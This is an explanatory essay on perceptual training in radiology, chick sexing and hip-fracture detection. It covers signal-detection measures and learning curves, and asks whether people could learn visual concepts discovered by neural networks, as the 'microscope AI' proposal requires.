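# What perceptual training in radiology and other expert fields shows about the visual concepts people can learn from machines

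## What perceptual training is and how its results are measured

Perceptual training is practice that teaches people to tell images apart. The learner sees many images in quick succession, gives an answer for each, and immediately finds out whether it was right. In radiology, pathology and several other fields, it has taken novices part or all of the way to expert accuracy. Trainers have mostly used it to teach distinctions that some expert could already make. Neural networks can now make distinctions that no expert could. For example, a network can tell from a photograph of the retina whether the patient is a man or a woman, which eye doctors had not known how to do. Could people learn to see such differences by practising on enough examples?

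The answer matters for a proposal in AI safety research to learn from models instead of deploying them, because the proposal depends on people being able to understand what they find inside the models. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, described it as "microscope AI" in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). Developers train a network only to predict some body of data, and check that it does no goal-directed optimisation of its own. People then study the inside of the network to learn what it has picked up about the data, and use that knowledge in their own decisions, so the model itself never acts. The idea comes from Chris Olah, who develops methods for interpreting the insides of networks. Hubinger's earlier post *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019) gives the example of Google Translate, where a microscope would let people study the linguistic knowledge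 the product contains instead of just getting translations from it. By Hubinger's account, Olah doubted that microscopes could compete with AI agents, and guessed that the concepts inside networks would become clearer up to roughly human ability and "alien" beyond it.

People do not always learn new concepts from machines. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) contrasts AlphaGo, a program whose play gave human Go players new intuitions, with AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins at a superhuman level but has so far remained a tool. One way to teach people a machine's concept is to describe it in words. *Glyph* (2026) describes a system that extracts concepts from clinical data and tests interpretations of them, counting a concept as interpretable if the interpretation supports at least 75% accuracy in telling examples apart.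 Of the concepts it drew from radiology reports and linked to future disease, 88.6% passed. This result is less encouraging than it sounds, because the reports already describe the findings in words, and earlier researchers had struggled to interpret the features of radiological models. Perceptual training needs only images and labels, not a verbal description of the concept.

### Practice and stated rules

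Perceptual training aims to produce perceptual learning, which is a lasting improvement, through practice, in picking out the visual information a task needs. Kellman (2013) builds on this definition, which goes back to the psychologist Eleanor Gibson, in *Adaptive and Perceptual Learning Technologies in Medical Education and Training*. He distinguishes discovery, in which learners come to find the relevant features and ignore the rest, from fluency, in which they extract those features faster and with less effort. Learners have to discover a distinction that nobody can yet see before they can become fluent at it.

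Learning a stated rule is different from perceptual training. A student can memorise in a minute that a lung nodule with a spiky edge is more likely to be cancer, and then fail to notice the nodule. Waite, Grigorian and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology*, cite studies in which missed findings made up 60–80% of radiologists' interpretive errors, and point out that knowing what to look for does not ensure seeing it. The two kinds of learning separate more clearly in people with global amnesia, who can hardly form new conscious memories but have improved with practice at judging whether two lines are aligned, and kept the improvement for a week. A rule can still help a learner decide where to look, but the skill does not consist in being able to state one.

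Perceptual training teaches people to classify new images rather than remember old ones. A tumour in a new scan will differ in size, position and contrast from every tumour in the training set, and the surrounding anatomy will differ too. Kellman therefore recommends training in which images seldom or never repeat. The positive examples vary in every property irrelevant to the category, and the negative examples share those properties, so learners cannot rely on, say, the brightness of the film. In each trial, learners classify an image quickly and get feedback.

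Before labelling images to teach a machine-discovered visual concept, a trainer must also decide whether the correct answer is the model's output or the truth. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) defines a machine concept as a property whose value for any input is some function of the machine, and proposes testing a person's grasp of it by having them predict that value for new examples. A learner who reproduces the model's mistakes would get a perfect score on this test. Medical training studies usually score answers against the patient's actual condition, so the same learner would lose marks for those mistakes.

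### What changes in the visual system

Researchers disagree about what practice changes. On the reweighting account, early vision stays the same, and later stages of processing change how much they rely on each of its outputs. On the retuning account, early vision becomes more sensitive to the features the task requires.

Petrov, Dosher and Lu (2005), in *The Dynamics of Perceptual Learning*, built the reweighting account into a working model that takes the same grey-scale images as a human observer. Each image passes through a fixed set of channels with noisy outputs. Each channel responds best to stripes of one orientation and fineness, much as cells in the first visual areas of the brain do. A decision unit multiplies each channel's output by a weight, adds the results, and answers "left" or "right" depending on the sign of the total. After every trial, a simple rule adjusts only the weights,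 giving more weight to channels whose activity goes with the correct answer, so that channels carrying mostly noise lose influence.

To test the model, Petrov and colleagues had 13 people judge whether a small striped patch leaned 10° to the left or right of vertical, over eight days and 9,600 trials. The patch sat in visual noise that also leaned, to the left for some stretches of trials and to the right for others. Average d′, a measure of discrimination where 0 is chance, rose from 0.89 to 1.83. Each time the noise changed direction, performance fell by about 40% of the total gain before recovering, and the falls were no smaller after five switches. A single set of weights that practice keeps readjusting to the current background would produce this pattern. If people had built a separate skill for each background, the falls should have become smaller.

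The same researchers then froze the weights in their model and sharpened the channels instead, to test how much retuning alone could improve performance. Sharpening by 50% raised d′ by less than 10%, whereas their human observers had gained 108%. Recordings from trained monkeys showed a similar gap. The strongest sharpening then on record in the primary visual cortex was about 30%, in a study where the animals' thresholds had improved at least tenfold.

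Some researchers still defend retuning, and *Occipital and parietal non-invasive brain stimulation enhances perceptual learning and transfer* (2026) sets out their evidence, which includes those monkey recordings and brain scans showing stronger responses at the place in the visual field where people had practised. Newer work suggests that neither account is complete. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Specific expertise from diffuse feedback*, recorded from V4, a middle stage of the visual system, while two macaques learned to find a line of aligned bars among random ones. The first 95 milliseconds of the response, which mainly reflect signals coming up from the eye, stayed the same throughout training. The later part, which feedback from higher areas influences, grew steadily, even in cells that respond best to a quite different orientation. The incoming signal was therefore stable, as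 reweighting requires, but learning changed the response well before any final decision stage. A study of two monkeys on one task will not settle the dispute. Consorti and Sale (2025), in *How perceptual learning rewires brain connectivity*, write that the mechanism is still not thoroughly understood, and Dosher and colleagues (2020) allow that retuning and reweighting may both occur.

If reweighting is most of the story, it has a hard consequence for concepts that come from machines. Practice can then only redistribute weight among signals that the visual system already produces. Where none of those signals differs between the two kinds of image, no set of weights will separate them, and d′ will stay at 0 after ten trials or ten thousand. A difference in brightness too slight for the eye to register is the plainest example. A network reads pixel values as numbers and has no such threshold.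 (Software could exaggerate the difference until people saw it, but they would then be learning from a different image.)

It is less clear what perceptual training can achieve when the information lies only in a combination of visual features. Suppose that in one kind of image two features are either both present or both absent, while in the other kind exactly one of them is present. If each feature on its own is equally common in both kinds, no weighted sum of the two can sort all the images correctly, but a network with several layers can do so easily. Petrov and colleagues' task did not require this, because a weighted sum came close to separating its two categories, and they left open whether human perceptual learning can handle more complicated boundaries. People also have more to work with than the stripe detectors in that study. They already combine features in elaborate ways to recognise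 faces, and radiologists presumably use those later stages of visual processing too. It is hard to work out from theory how much of what a network uses is already available to people, so this has to be tested by training them.

The model can learn without outside feedback if it starts above chance, because its own answers are then right more often than wrong and can stand in for the correct ones. A person learning a distinction that nobody has seen before starts at chance, so their guesses can't be used this way and the labels have to come from outside.

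### d′, forced choice and AUC

Training studies report their results in several units, so comparing the raw percentages is misleading. Percent correct is the most familiar unit but the least informative. It depends on the mix of images. If one scan in a hundred is abnormal, an observer who always answers "normal" scores 99%. It also combines how well an observer can tell normal images from abnormal ones with how readily they answer "abnormal".

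Signal detection theory pulls these apart. It treats each image as giving the observer some amount of evidence for abnormality, with abnormal images giving more on average, and assumes that the observer answers "abnormal" whenever the evidence passes a certain level, the criterion. The hit rate is the share of abnormal images that get this answer. The false-alarm rate is the share of normal images that get it too. Then

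d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

where z converts a proportion into the point on a standard bell curve that has that proportion of the curve below it; z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A mammogram training study, *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms*, uses d′ in this form and reports the leaning towards one answer separately, as the sum of the same two z values divided by −2. A negative result means a leaning towards "abnormal".

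A reader with no leaning and a d′ of 0.97 has a hit rate of 69% and a false-alarm rate of 31%, and gets 69% right on a set that is half abnormal. A second reader with the same d′ can tell abnormal from normal equally well, but a strong leaning towards "abnormal" might give them 90% hits and 62% false alarms, so that they get only 64% right. Psychologists often call d′ "sensitivity", but doctors use that word for the hit rate alone, so *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*, another mammogram study, avoids it.

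In a two-alternative forced choice task, the observer sees one normal and one abnormal image and has to pick the abnormal one. Guessing gives 50% correct answers on average. A tendency to answer "abnormal" doesn't affect the score, because the observer must give that answer for exactly one of the images. Experimenters can balance out a preference for the left-hand or earlier image by varying where or when the abnormal one appears.

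Researchers usually report a model's performance as its AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The model gives every image a score. Each cut-off on the scores yields a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, and plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every cut-off produces the curve. The area under it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Human readers' ratings of suspicion can be plotted the same way, and the "glimpse" study did this by moving the cut-off from 10 to 90 in steps of ten. *Bone Suppression Increases the Visibility of Invasive Pulmonary Aspergillosis in Chest Radiographs* explains the area as the chance that a diseased case gets a more suspicious score than a normal one.

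Picking the more suspicious of two images is exactly what a forced choice asks for, and so the two numbers are the same quantity. The proof is short, and *A Generalized ideal observer model for decoding sensory neural responses* gives it in a few lines. Draw a normal image at random and let its score be r₀. The chance that a random abnormal image, with score r₁, beats it is the hit rate with the cut-off at r₀. Averaging over all normal images gives the chance of a correct choice in a random pair. But the normal images are also what moves the false-alarm rate along the horizontal axis as the cut-off slides, so the averaging adds up the height of the curve across its whole width:

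P(correct) = P(r₁ > r₀) = ∫ (hit rate) d(false-alarm rate) = AUC

People who score 75% in forced choice separate the images as well as a model whose AUC is 0.75, provided that both work on the same set of images and the pairs are random. This holds even if the scores are not normally distributed. If an experimenter matches each abnormal image with a normal one from a patient of the same age, age can no longer help to tell them apart, so the experimenter should calculate the model's score on those same pairs before comparing.

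Converting d′ to these percentages assumes that the evidence follows a bell curve of the same width for both kinds of image. The function Φ is the inverse of z and turns a point on the curve back into a proportion. On single images, the unbiased criterion is halfway between the two averages, d′/2 from each, so the observer is right with probability Φ(d′/2). In forced choice, the observer uses the difference in evidence between two images, which averages d′. Because both images contribute noise, that difference has a spread of √2 instead of 1, and the probability of a correct answer is Φ(d′/√2). For a d′ of 0.97, the observer is right with probability Φ(0.485), or about 69%, on single images and Φ(0.686), or about 75%, in forced choice.

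| d′ | Correct on single images, no bias | Correct in forced choice (equal to AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 64% |
| 0.97 | 69% | 75% |
| 1.5 | 77% | 86% |
| 2 | 84% | 92% |
| 3 | 93% | 98% |

Both percentages in a row describe the same ability, so 75% in a forced-choice study is no better than 69% in a study with single images. On this scale, Petrov and colleagues' observers went from an AUC of about 0.74 to about 0.90. The assumption of equal widths is often only roughly true, since abnormal images tend to vary more than normal ones. *Parsimonious estimation of signal detection models from confidence ratings* gives the general formula, AUC = Φ(μ/√(1 + σ²)), where μ is the distance between the two averages and σ is the spread for abnormal images when the spread for normal ones is 1. Setting σ to 1 gives the simpler version.

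### The learning curve

A before-and-after score leaves out how the improvement came about and whether it had finished. For that, researchers fit a curve to performance over the course of training, most often one with three parameters:

performance after t trials = start + (asymptote − start) × (1 − e^(−rate × t))

The start is where the learner begins, the asymptote is the level the curve approaches with continued practice, and the rate is how quickly it gets there. On this exponential curve, each trial closes the same share of the remaining gap. *Learning to explore the structure of kinematic objects in a virtual environment* explains that under the power law, an older alternative, that share shrinks with practice. The choice affects forecasts because a power law leaves more of the improvement for late in training. In *Assessing the functions underlying learning using by-trial and by-participant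 models*, Cochrane and Green (2021) recruited 132 students for one of two visual tasks, with roughly 800 trials on each of two days, and fitted five curves to each student's trial-by-trial answers. The exponential family performed best in both tasks. For judging the direction of moving dots, the best version was one that allows a slow start.

Cochrane and Green also warn against fitting straight lines to learning curves. On a typical curve, a line fitted to the first 50 trials is steep and soon predicts more than 100% correct, while a line fitted to 500 trials is much flatter and misses the rapid early gains. Two studies may therefore report different "improvement per hour" only because one ran for longer.

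A learner can reach a plateau before reaching the asymptote. A plateau is a stretch of the learning curve over which more practice brings no measurable gain, and what is measurable depends on the test. Suppose a learner starts at a d′ of 0.5, has an asymptote of 1.5, and closes a fifth of the remaining gap in each session. After five sessions d′ is 1.17, after ten it is 1.39, and after twenty it is 1.49. The last ten sessions add only 0.10, but with a test of 100 images the standard error of d′ at this level is about 0.27, so the learner will seem to have stopped improving well before reaching the asymptote. Guo and colleagues report a similar plateau in two monkeys, neither of which became significantly more accurate over the last six of 15 training days. But one monkey may well have been improving, because the correlation between its accuracy and day was still 0.65, and with only six points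 it would have had to exceed 0.81 to be significant.

The terms are easy to confuse because some researchers use "plateau" for the fitted maximum, as *Mechanisms of offline motor learning at a microscale of seconds* does for finger-tapping. A fitted asymptote is only as accurate as the formula used to estimate it. It extrapolates from one way of training, and the three-parameter curve cannot represent a learner who levels off for a week, then notices a new cue and improves again.

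### Lower bounds and upper bounds

The accuracy that novices reach after training is a lower bound on how well people can do a task. For example, people with no medical training have learned to recognise appendicitis on CT scans, and longer or better training could only raise the bound they set. The bound holds for the concept only if the learners show transfer, meaning improvement on images that were not part of their training. Perceptual learning can be surprisingly narrow. Guo and colleagues' monkeys fell back almost to their starting accuracy when the hidden line was rotated by 90°. *Insights into perceptual learning* (Lu, 2026) describes a reanalysis of more than 200,000 trials in which people who always saw the target in one place improved mainly in that place, whereas those whose target alternated between two places, or was sometimes absent, transferred their improvement to a new place.

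A failed training study shows only that a particular group did not learn from a particular course of training. It does not establish an upper bound, meaning a level shown to be beyond people. The course may have been too short. Petrov and colleagues' learning curves had a time constant of about 3,000 trials, so an experiment that stopped after 300 would have measured around a tenth of the eventual gain and might have reported none. The course may also have lacked easy examples. Their analysis predicts that learners need enough images that are easy to tell apart early on, because someone who starts out relying on the wrong features can go on reinforcing the mistake. Or the training schedule may have prevented learning. Dosher and colleagues recount a well-known case in which mixing versions of a contrast task in the same training largely disrupted learning.

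Establishing an upper bound on human performance requires an argument about the images or the eye, for instance that the difference falls below the smallest contrast people can detect on the screen used. Without such an argument, the best evidence would be many different courses of training, with different feedback and plenty of trials, that all level off at about the same performance. The model's AUC is not an upper bound either, because it shows only that the images contain at least that much information. A better model, or conceivably a well-trained person, might extract more.

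## Sexing day-old chicks

Egg producers want only hens, but male and female chicks look alike for about the first month. Chick sexers tell them apart within a day of hatching by looking inside the vent, the opening below the tail. This skill was said to take years to learn. But in Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, people with no experience sorted a set of photographs more accurately than professional sexers did after about a minute of written instruction. For some visual skills, then, the hard part may be finding out what to look at, and learning to see it may be easy.

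### The trade and its training

The sexer squeezes out the chick's droppings, then uses both thumbs and a forefinger to turn the vent inside out. This exposes the "bead", a swelling about the size of a pinhead. Biederman and Shiffrar watched Heimer Carlson, a Californian who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, examine each bead for about half a second under magnification and a 200-watt bulb. Opening the vent also takes skill. Forsyth (1934), in *Learning to Sex Chicks*, warned beginners that the bead stays hidden if they turn the vent out too little, and the intestine slides out and covers it if they turn it too far.

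Three researchers at an experiment station in Chiba, Japan, developed the method in 1924. Nishio (2019) reports in *Sexing Chicks* that they had found that male chicks have a slight bump in the vent and females do not. Manabu Kojima, a poultry farmer, trained at the station, but when he tried the technique at home, he found doubtful bumps on many of his females. He examined 20,000 chicks before he produced a guide to the different forms. Beeson (1934), in *Chick Sexing*, estimated that about 40% of females still have a perceptible bump at hatching.

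Beeson wrote for Canadian poultry farmers, some of whom had asked him whether the method required an extra sense that only a few Japanese people had. Students in local classes soon showed that it did not. Forsyth helped to teach 15 hatcherymen in Ontario for four days, after which six could sex live chicks with 90–95% accuracy and the rest with at least 80%. He was organising more classes and did not say how many chicks he tested them on. Canadian Poultry Magazine's *Chick Sexing News* (1934) gives scores for three students on a two-week course in British Columbia, who averaged 80–83% on 75 chicks each.

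Professional standards took much longer to reach. Biederman and Shiffrar interviewed five sexers, who estimated that they had needed an average of 2.4 months to reach 95% accuracy and between two and six years to reach their best. Their best averaged 99.4% at 960 chicks an hour. These figures are recollections, but hatcheries kept careful records because they paid for each correctly sexed bird. Other accounts are similar. In *Japanese American Chick Sexers in Chicago*, Yokota (2016) describes three to four months of night classes, and one former sexer told him that it took about three years, including an apprenticeship, to become good. The Poultry Site's *Prospects Fading for Chicken Sexers* (2010) reports that professionals sex 8,000 chicks a day with 99.7% accuracy.

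The last few percentage points mattered because mistakes were expensive. One hatchery in the 1960s paid a cent for each correct chick and charged 35 cents for each error, so a sexer had to be right about 97% of the time to break even. Many trainees never reached that accuracy or did not stay. A sexer quoted by Yokota recalled that of the dozen or so who started, only about three kept going. Long hours and constant travel may have driven out more trainees than poor accuracy did, but the accuracy figures for professionals still describe a selected group.

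### A minute of instruction

Biederman knew the problem from a textbook by Eleanor Gibson, which reproduced 18 pictures of beads, nine male and nine female, that T. H. Canfield had published in 1941. Biederman had studied the pictures on and off for almost two decades without working out how the sexes differed, and nearly all the other psychologists he asked had failed too. He and Shiffrar asked Carlson to circle the critical area in each picture. When they compared the circled areas, they saw that the male beads were convex and the female ones flat or concave. They sketched the difference, and Carlson agreed that it distinguished the sexes.

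To test the rule, they recruited 36 students and academics with no experience of chick sexing, half in Santa Cruz and half in Buffalo. Everyone sorted the 18 pictures without feedback, knowing that half were male. The Santa Cruz group then read a single sheet of instructions with two examples of each sex. The instructions were to find the two large cylindrical lobes near the bottom of the picture and look between or just above their ends. A round, full swelling, like a ball or a watermelon, meant a male. A flat one, or one pointed like an upside-down pine tree, meant a female. Both groups then sorted the same pictures again in a different order. The five professionals, who had worked full-time for 24 years on average, also sorted them.

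| | Correct, all pictures counted equally | Correct, weighted by how common each form is |
|---|---|---|
| Novices before instruction | 60.5% | 65.3% |
| Novices after instruction | 84% | 89.8% |
| Professionals | 72% | 84.1% |

The uninstructed group went from 59.0% to 54.1%, so a second look alone did not help. The groups came from two universities and were not randomly assigned, but that difference is unlikely to explain a gap this large. The instructed novices' d′ rose from roughly 0.5 to 2, which corresponds to a rise from about 65% to 92% in forced choice.

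The instruction also changed which pictures the novices got wrong. Biederman and Shiffrar scored each picture by how often the novices judged it correctly and how often the professionals did. The correlation between the two groups' scores rose from .21 before instruction to .82 after it, so the novices' scores went from predicting 4% of the variation in the professionals' scores to predicting 67%. After instruction, the novices' scores correlated less with their own earlier scores (.63) than with the professionals'. For novices who received no instruction, scores on the two attempts correlated at .87.

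The correlation of .82 is based on only 18 pictures, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly .57 to .93. It is still good evidence that the professionals relied on something close to the shape of the bead, because novices who had learned an unrelated trick would have had no particular reason to fail on the same pictures as the professionals.

### Is finding the feature the hard part?

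People had kept chickens for thousands of years before anyone found a way to sex them at a day old, and a psychologist of perception had studied labelled pictures for years without success. Once somebody described the feature, it took only a minute to learn. Biederman and Shiffrar concluded that when a feature is small, variable or buried in a complex object, teachers should point it out rather than hope that students discover it. They gave tanks as another example. Few people who have watched military parades on television can tell NATO tanks from Warsaw Pact ones, but one rule is enough to separate the seven models in their drawing. If the back of the turret is completely curved, the tank belongs to the Warsaw Pact.

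If this holds more widely, a network that can make a new visual distinction has already done the difficult part, and people might learn the distinction quickly once someone works out where in the image the difference is and what it looks like. The researchers who taught people to tell men's retinas from women's cite the chick experiment to explain their result.

The experiment is weaker evidence for this than it appears from the headline numbers, because Biederman and Shiffrar derived their rule from the same 18 pictures they tested it on. They did not test transfer, and a rule fitted to so few examples may partly describe quirks of those examples. The rule probably also captures a real difference, since some sexers independently described males as "round" and females as "pointy". But the novices would probably have scored below 84% on 18 new pictures of the same difficulty.

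The comparison is also unfair to the professionals. Canfield had made the pictures to show rare and difficult forms, and two of the nine male pictures show forms that together made up 0.58% of the males in his sample. Weighting the scores by how common each form is closes about half of the gap between the professionals' 72% on the pictures and their accuracy at work. Biederman and Shiffrar guessed that the rest came from using still pictures, because a sexer who is unsure about a live chick can press and release the bead and watch its shape change. In one picture, the camera angle made a concave female bead look convex, and all five professionals called it male. So the novices outscored experts who lacked some of their usual evidence, and Biederman and Shiffrar thought it highly unlikely that their trainees could match professionals on the job.

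On live birds, even the novices' weighted score of 89.8% would have been a commercial disaster. At a cent per correct chick and 35 cents per error, they would have lost about $2.67 on every hundred. The step from 95% to 99.4%, which took professionals years, looks small in percentages. In d′, however, it runs from about 3.3 to 5.0, a slightly larger gain than the minute of instruction produced. (The conversion is rough at this end of the scale, especially if the remaining errors cluster in a few unusual forms.)

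Professionals said they spent those years learning "types". One put the number at 45 for each sex, and another had heard there were over 1,000. Mississippi State University Extension's *Sexing Day Old Chicks* says there are over fifteen shapes to consider. Biederman and Shiffrar suggest that the simple contrast is not apparent in some rare types, so the sexer has to recognise the type and use whatever distinguishes the sexes within it. Sexers would learn these types slowly because they seldom see them. The two uncommon male forms that made up 0.58% of Canfield's males, for example, would turn up about three times in a thousand chicks. An album of such forms, with the critical features marked, might therefore save a lot of time.

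The researchers believed that no pictures of the variations existed except Canfield's, and none of their five professionals remembered learning from diagrams. But in 1934 Beeson had told beginners to compare live chicks with the photographs in the textbook *Sexing Baby Chicks*. He had done so himself and reached about 80% accuracy after two weeks of occasional practice. Some early learners had the kind of help that the experiment provided and still took much longer than a minute to learn, partly because they had to learn to open the vent.

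Kojima knew where to look from the start, but he had learned that males have a bump, and the bump's shape is a better clue than its presence. His 20,000 chicks may therefore be weaker evidence against the argument than they seem. The novices in 1987 seem to have started with much the same idea. Biederman and Shiffrar think they mostly took a prominent bump to mean a male, which would explain why they scored about 60% before any instruction. Learners therefore had to find the right place and then the right difference to look for there, and someone who has done only the first can remain stuck at modest accuracy.

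The argument is strongest for the common forms. Forsyth's students learned to sort most live chicks correctly within four days, whereas nobody had managed it before 1924. The argument also depends on the kind of feature people must find. Biederman and Shiffrar call convexity a nonaccidental property, one that an object keeps from almost any viewpoint. People judge such properties quickly, but are slow and inaccurate at judging lengths or degrees of curvature. Rules that combine independent features, such as "six wheels and a curved hatch", are extremely hard to learn. A network may well rely on such combinations. If it does, telling people the rule would help much less than it did with the chicks.

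### What sexers can say about what they see

Later writers have mostly used chick sexing to illustrate a different point, that experts cannot explain what they do. In APQC's *David Eagleman explains why getting autopilot will improve KM*, the neuroscientist David Eagleman gives it as an example of knowledge that people pick up unconsciously and usually cannot put into words for others. The case also interests philosophers because the sexer seems to know a chick's sex without being able to give a reason. Horsey (2002), in *The art of chicken sexing*, quotes a sexer who said of a chick, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel."

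The evidence for such complete ignorance is weak. Carlson could circle the place that mattered in every picture and recognised the rule when he saw it drawn. A former sexer told Yokota that female organs were shiny, "like how a moon shines", and male ones dull. That description is clear, but the cue differs from the one in the experiment, and none of Biederman and Shiffrar's professionals reported using colour regularly. Experts may be able to name a feature that isn't the one they rely on most.

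Thornton (2020), in *Tacit knowledge second stab*, objects on similar grounds to the philosophers Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, whose account implies that sexers have no idea how they do it. He replies that sexers often learned with diagrams, which they outgrew once the skill became second nature, and that they have to judge at once because handling the chick alters the visual cue. He still counts the skill as tacit knowledge, but in the weaker sense that people can convey it by demonstration, in context, to someone able to see what they are pointing at. The instruction sheet fits this description well, because its words would mean little to a reader who had no picture of a vent to apply them to.

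Horsey argues that the sexers' inability to explain how they do it is ordinary, since nobody can say exactly how they recognise a chair or a tiger either. Fluent readers often say yes when asked whether "rows" is a flower, which suggests that they convert letters into sounds without noticing, even though they feel that they take in whole words at a glance. On his account, expert sexers likewise use separate cues they are no longer aware of. People can learn such cues unconsciously, but only if they attend to the relevant part of what they see, so instruction works by directing their attention there.

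He supports this by noting that farmers handled chicks for millennia without learning to sex them. But those farmers did not look inside the vent, and they found out a chick's sex only weeks later, so they never had the labelled examples that perceptual training provides. Experts checked the professionals' decisions on live birds, so the professionals did have labelled examples, but they also knew to look at the bead. Chick sexing therefore does not show how much people can learn from labels alone when nobody can tell them where to look.

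## Hip fractures on X-rays

Unlike the chick-sexing novices, who were given a rule, students in Melbourne learned to spot broken hips only by practising on X-rays with feedback. Chen, HolcDorf and colleagues (2017), in *Perceptual training to improve hip fracture identification in conventional radiographs*, reported that the best students matched certified radiologists after less than an hour. The evidence supports this fairly well for a few people on one narrow task, but the average student still did worse than even junior radiologists.

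### Six experiments

The images came from patients at the Royal Melbourne Hospital who had broken the head or neck of the femur, the top end of the thigh bone. Surgeons had confirmed the fractures. The researchers cut each X-ray of the pelvis into two images, one of the broken hip and one of the unbroken hip, and mirrored the left hips so that every image looked like a right hip. Because each patient supplied one image of each kind, half of the images showed a fracture, and a learner could not get the answer from signs of age or sex or from the quality of the X-ray. The researchers left out hips with metal implants or bone tumours but kept those with arthritis or osteoporosis.

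The 142 novices, mostly undergraduates, each took part in one of six experiments. During practice, they learned after every answer whether it was correct. If they had made a mistake, they saw the image again with arrows pointing to any fracture. They then judged new images without feedback. Five certified radiologists, with an average of 8.5 years of experience, and five residents (doctors in their first or second year of radiology training) judged 180 images from the same pool without any practice.

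| Experiment | Novices | Different training images | Total views in training | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 200 | 200 | 180 |
| 2 | 25 | 62, all hard | 248 | 180 |
| 3 | 22 | 320 | 320 | 80 |
| 4 | 23 | 320, each shown twice | 640 | 80 |
| 5 | 24 | 640 | 640 | 80 |
| 6 | 25 | 640, each shown once on each of two days | 1,280 | 80 |

Only the first two groups were tested before training, and they got 55.9% right on a 20-image test. Accuracy after training rose with the number of views, except in Experiment 2. *Evaluating the effectiveness of different perceptual training methods* (Marris, Perfors and colleagues, 2023), a later study from the same laboratory, reports that after 1,280 views the average novice was right about 90% of the time and the experts 94%. Assuming no bias towards either answer, these accuracies correspond to a d′ of about 0.3 before training, 2.6 after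 it, and 3.1 for the experts.

The remaining gap looks small, but Chen and colleagues were unsure whether more practice would ever bring the average novice up to the residents' level. The residents had also studied rules and anatomy, which may have taught them something the novices did not learn from labelled images. The novices may also have rushed, since they spent 2.77 seconds on each image in training, while the experts took 4.62 seconds in their test.

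The average also excludes nine people from the first five experiments who never scored above 50%, which the researchers took as a sign that they were not trying. Judging by the group sizes in the statistical tests, seven of the nine were among the 48 people in Experiments 1 and 2, who had the least training, and two were among the 69 in Experiments 3 to 5. Some of the seven may therefore have been trying but learning slowly. Excluding them makes perceptual training look slightly more reliable than it was, at least in the short courses.

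### Hard images and repeated images

Artificial neural networks generally learn faster from difficult examples, and Chen and colleagues expected the same of people. For Experiment 2, they picked 62 images that the novices in Experiment 1 had classified correctly between 5% and 75% of the time, and showed the set four times to a second group. This group had more practice than the first (248 views against 200) but did much worse on the test, by 0.85 standard deviations.

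The researchers attribute this to the hard images being unrepresentative of those in the test. The group also saw few easy images, which learners need early on according to Petrov and colleagues' analysis. Some of the hard images may also have been misleading, since an image that only 5% of people classify correctly must look like the opposite of what it is. *Hip fracture or not?* shows, for example, a healthy hip crossed by a line of dense bone, which 67.4% of readers took for a fracture. Someone who practises mostly on such cases could learn to distrust cues that work for nearly every other hip.

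But Experiment 2 changed both the difficulty and the number of images. Its learners saw 62 different images, while the first group saw 200, so the lack of variety may explain part of their poorer learning. Comparing equal numbers of hard and randomly chosen images would separate the two effects. Until someone does that, the safe conclusion is that a small set of hard images is a poor way to start. This is a problem for anyone who wants to teach a visual concept discovered by a machine, because all the images are hard for people at first. The trainer could start with the images that the network classifies most confidently, but people may not find those easy.

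Learners who saw 320 images twice did as well on the test as learners who saw 640 images once. The test images were new, so learners could not have memorised the answers. Kellman had recommended that training images seldom or never repeat, but this result suggests that a trainer with a limited collection can repeat them. Confirmed medical images are expensive to gather, so halving the number needed saves money.

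With about 22 people in each group, though, the experiment would more likely than not have missed a difference of half a standard deviation. It also tested only showing a fairly large set of images twice, and showing 30 images twenty times might work much less well.

### The estimate of about 1,100 images

The claim that novices can match radiologists concerns only the five best novices in each experiment. Chen and colleagues argued that because radiologists are a selected group, a fair comparison needs selected novices too. They drew a straight line through the top fives' results in Experiments 4 to 6. The line reached the residents' average score at 1,037 images and the certified radiologists' at 1,121, which take 48 and 52 minutes at 2.77 seconds an image.

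The researchers chose the top five novices on the first half of the test and scored them on the second half. Using the same scores to select and evaluate them would have inflated the result, because some of them would have been lucky. The comparison is still uneven, because the novices were selected for being good at this task, whereas radiologists qualify through medical school and years of broader training. The best fifth of the novices were therefore compared with the average radiologist. People do differ in general visual ability, and the result is good evidence that some can learn the task to an expert standard, but it is little evidence of what a typical trainee would achieve.

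The figure of 1,121 counts views, including repeats of the same images. It lies between the 640 views of Experiments 4 and 5 and the 1,280 views of Experiment 6, in which people went through the same 640 images on two successive days, with a night's sleep in between. The times also seem to cover only looking at the images, without the feedback.

The estimate is less precise than its four digits suggest. Each top five made only 200 scored judgements, 40 per person. *Computer vs human* (Adams, Chen and colleagues, 2018), a later paper from the same group, reports that the top novices reached 90.5% after 640 images, so the line had to rise about 3.5 percentage points to reach the radiologists. On those figures, chance variation in the test answers alone gives the estimate a standard error of roughly 200 views. The true crossing point could easily be anywhere from 700 to 1,500 views, and differences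 between individuals widen the range further.

A straight line probably makes the estimate too high, if anything, because learning curves usually flatten. A flattening curve between the same two end points runs above the line, so it would reach the experts' level sooner. The main claim does not depend on the line, because the top five in Experiment 6 scored above the experts after 1,280 views, or about 59 minutes of looking.

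The standard they beat is a weaker part of the argument. It comes from only five radiologists and five residents, and the two groups barely differed on these images despite the radiologists' seven more years of experience. On the line that Chen and colleagues drew, the 84 images between the two estimates correspond to only about 0.6 of a percentage point. A test on which specialists do little better than near-beginners in their own field leaves out most of what specialists know, so matching them on it is a smaller achievement than it sounds.

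*Perceptual learning in the identification of lung cancer in chest radiographs*, a study whose own novices started at chance, also objects that a task must be easy if people score above chance before any training. A broken bone can look broken to anyone, but the hip-fracture novices started at 55.9%, only slightly better than guessing, and learned nearly all of their eventual skill during the experiment. Their above-chance start matters more because, as in Petrov and colleagues' model, it can let people learn without feedback. The novices kept improving during the test, which gave no feedback, so the researchers shortened it from 180 images to 80.

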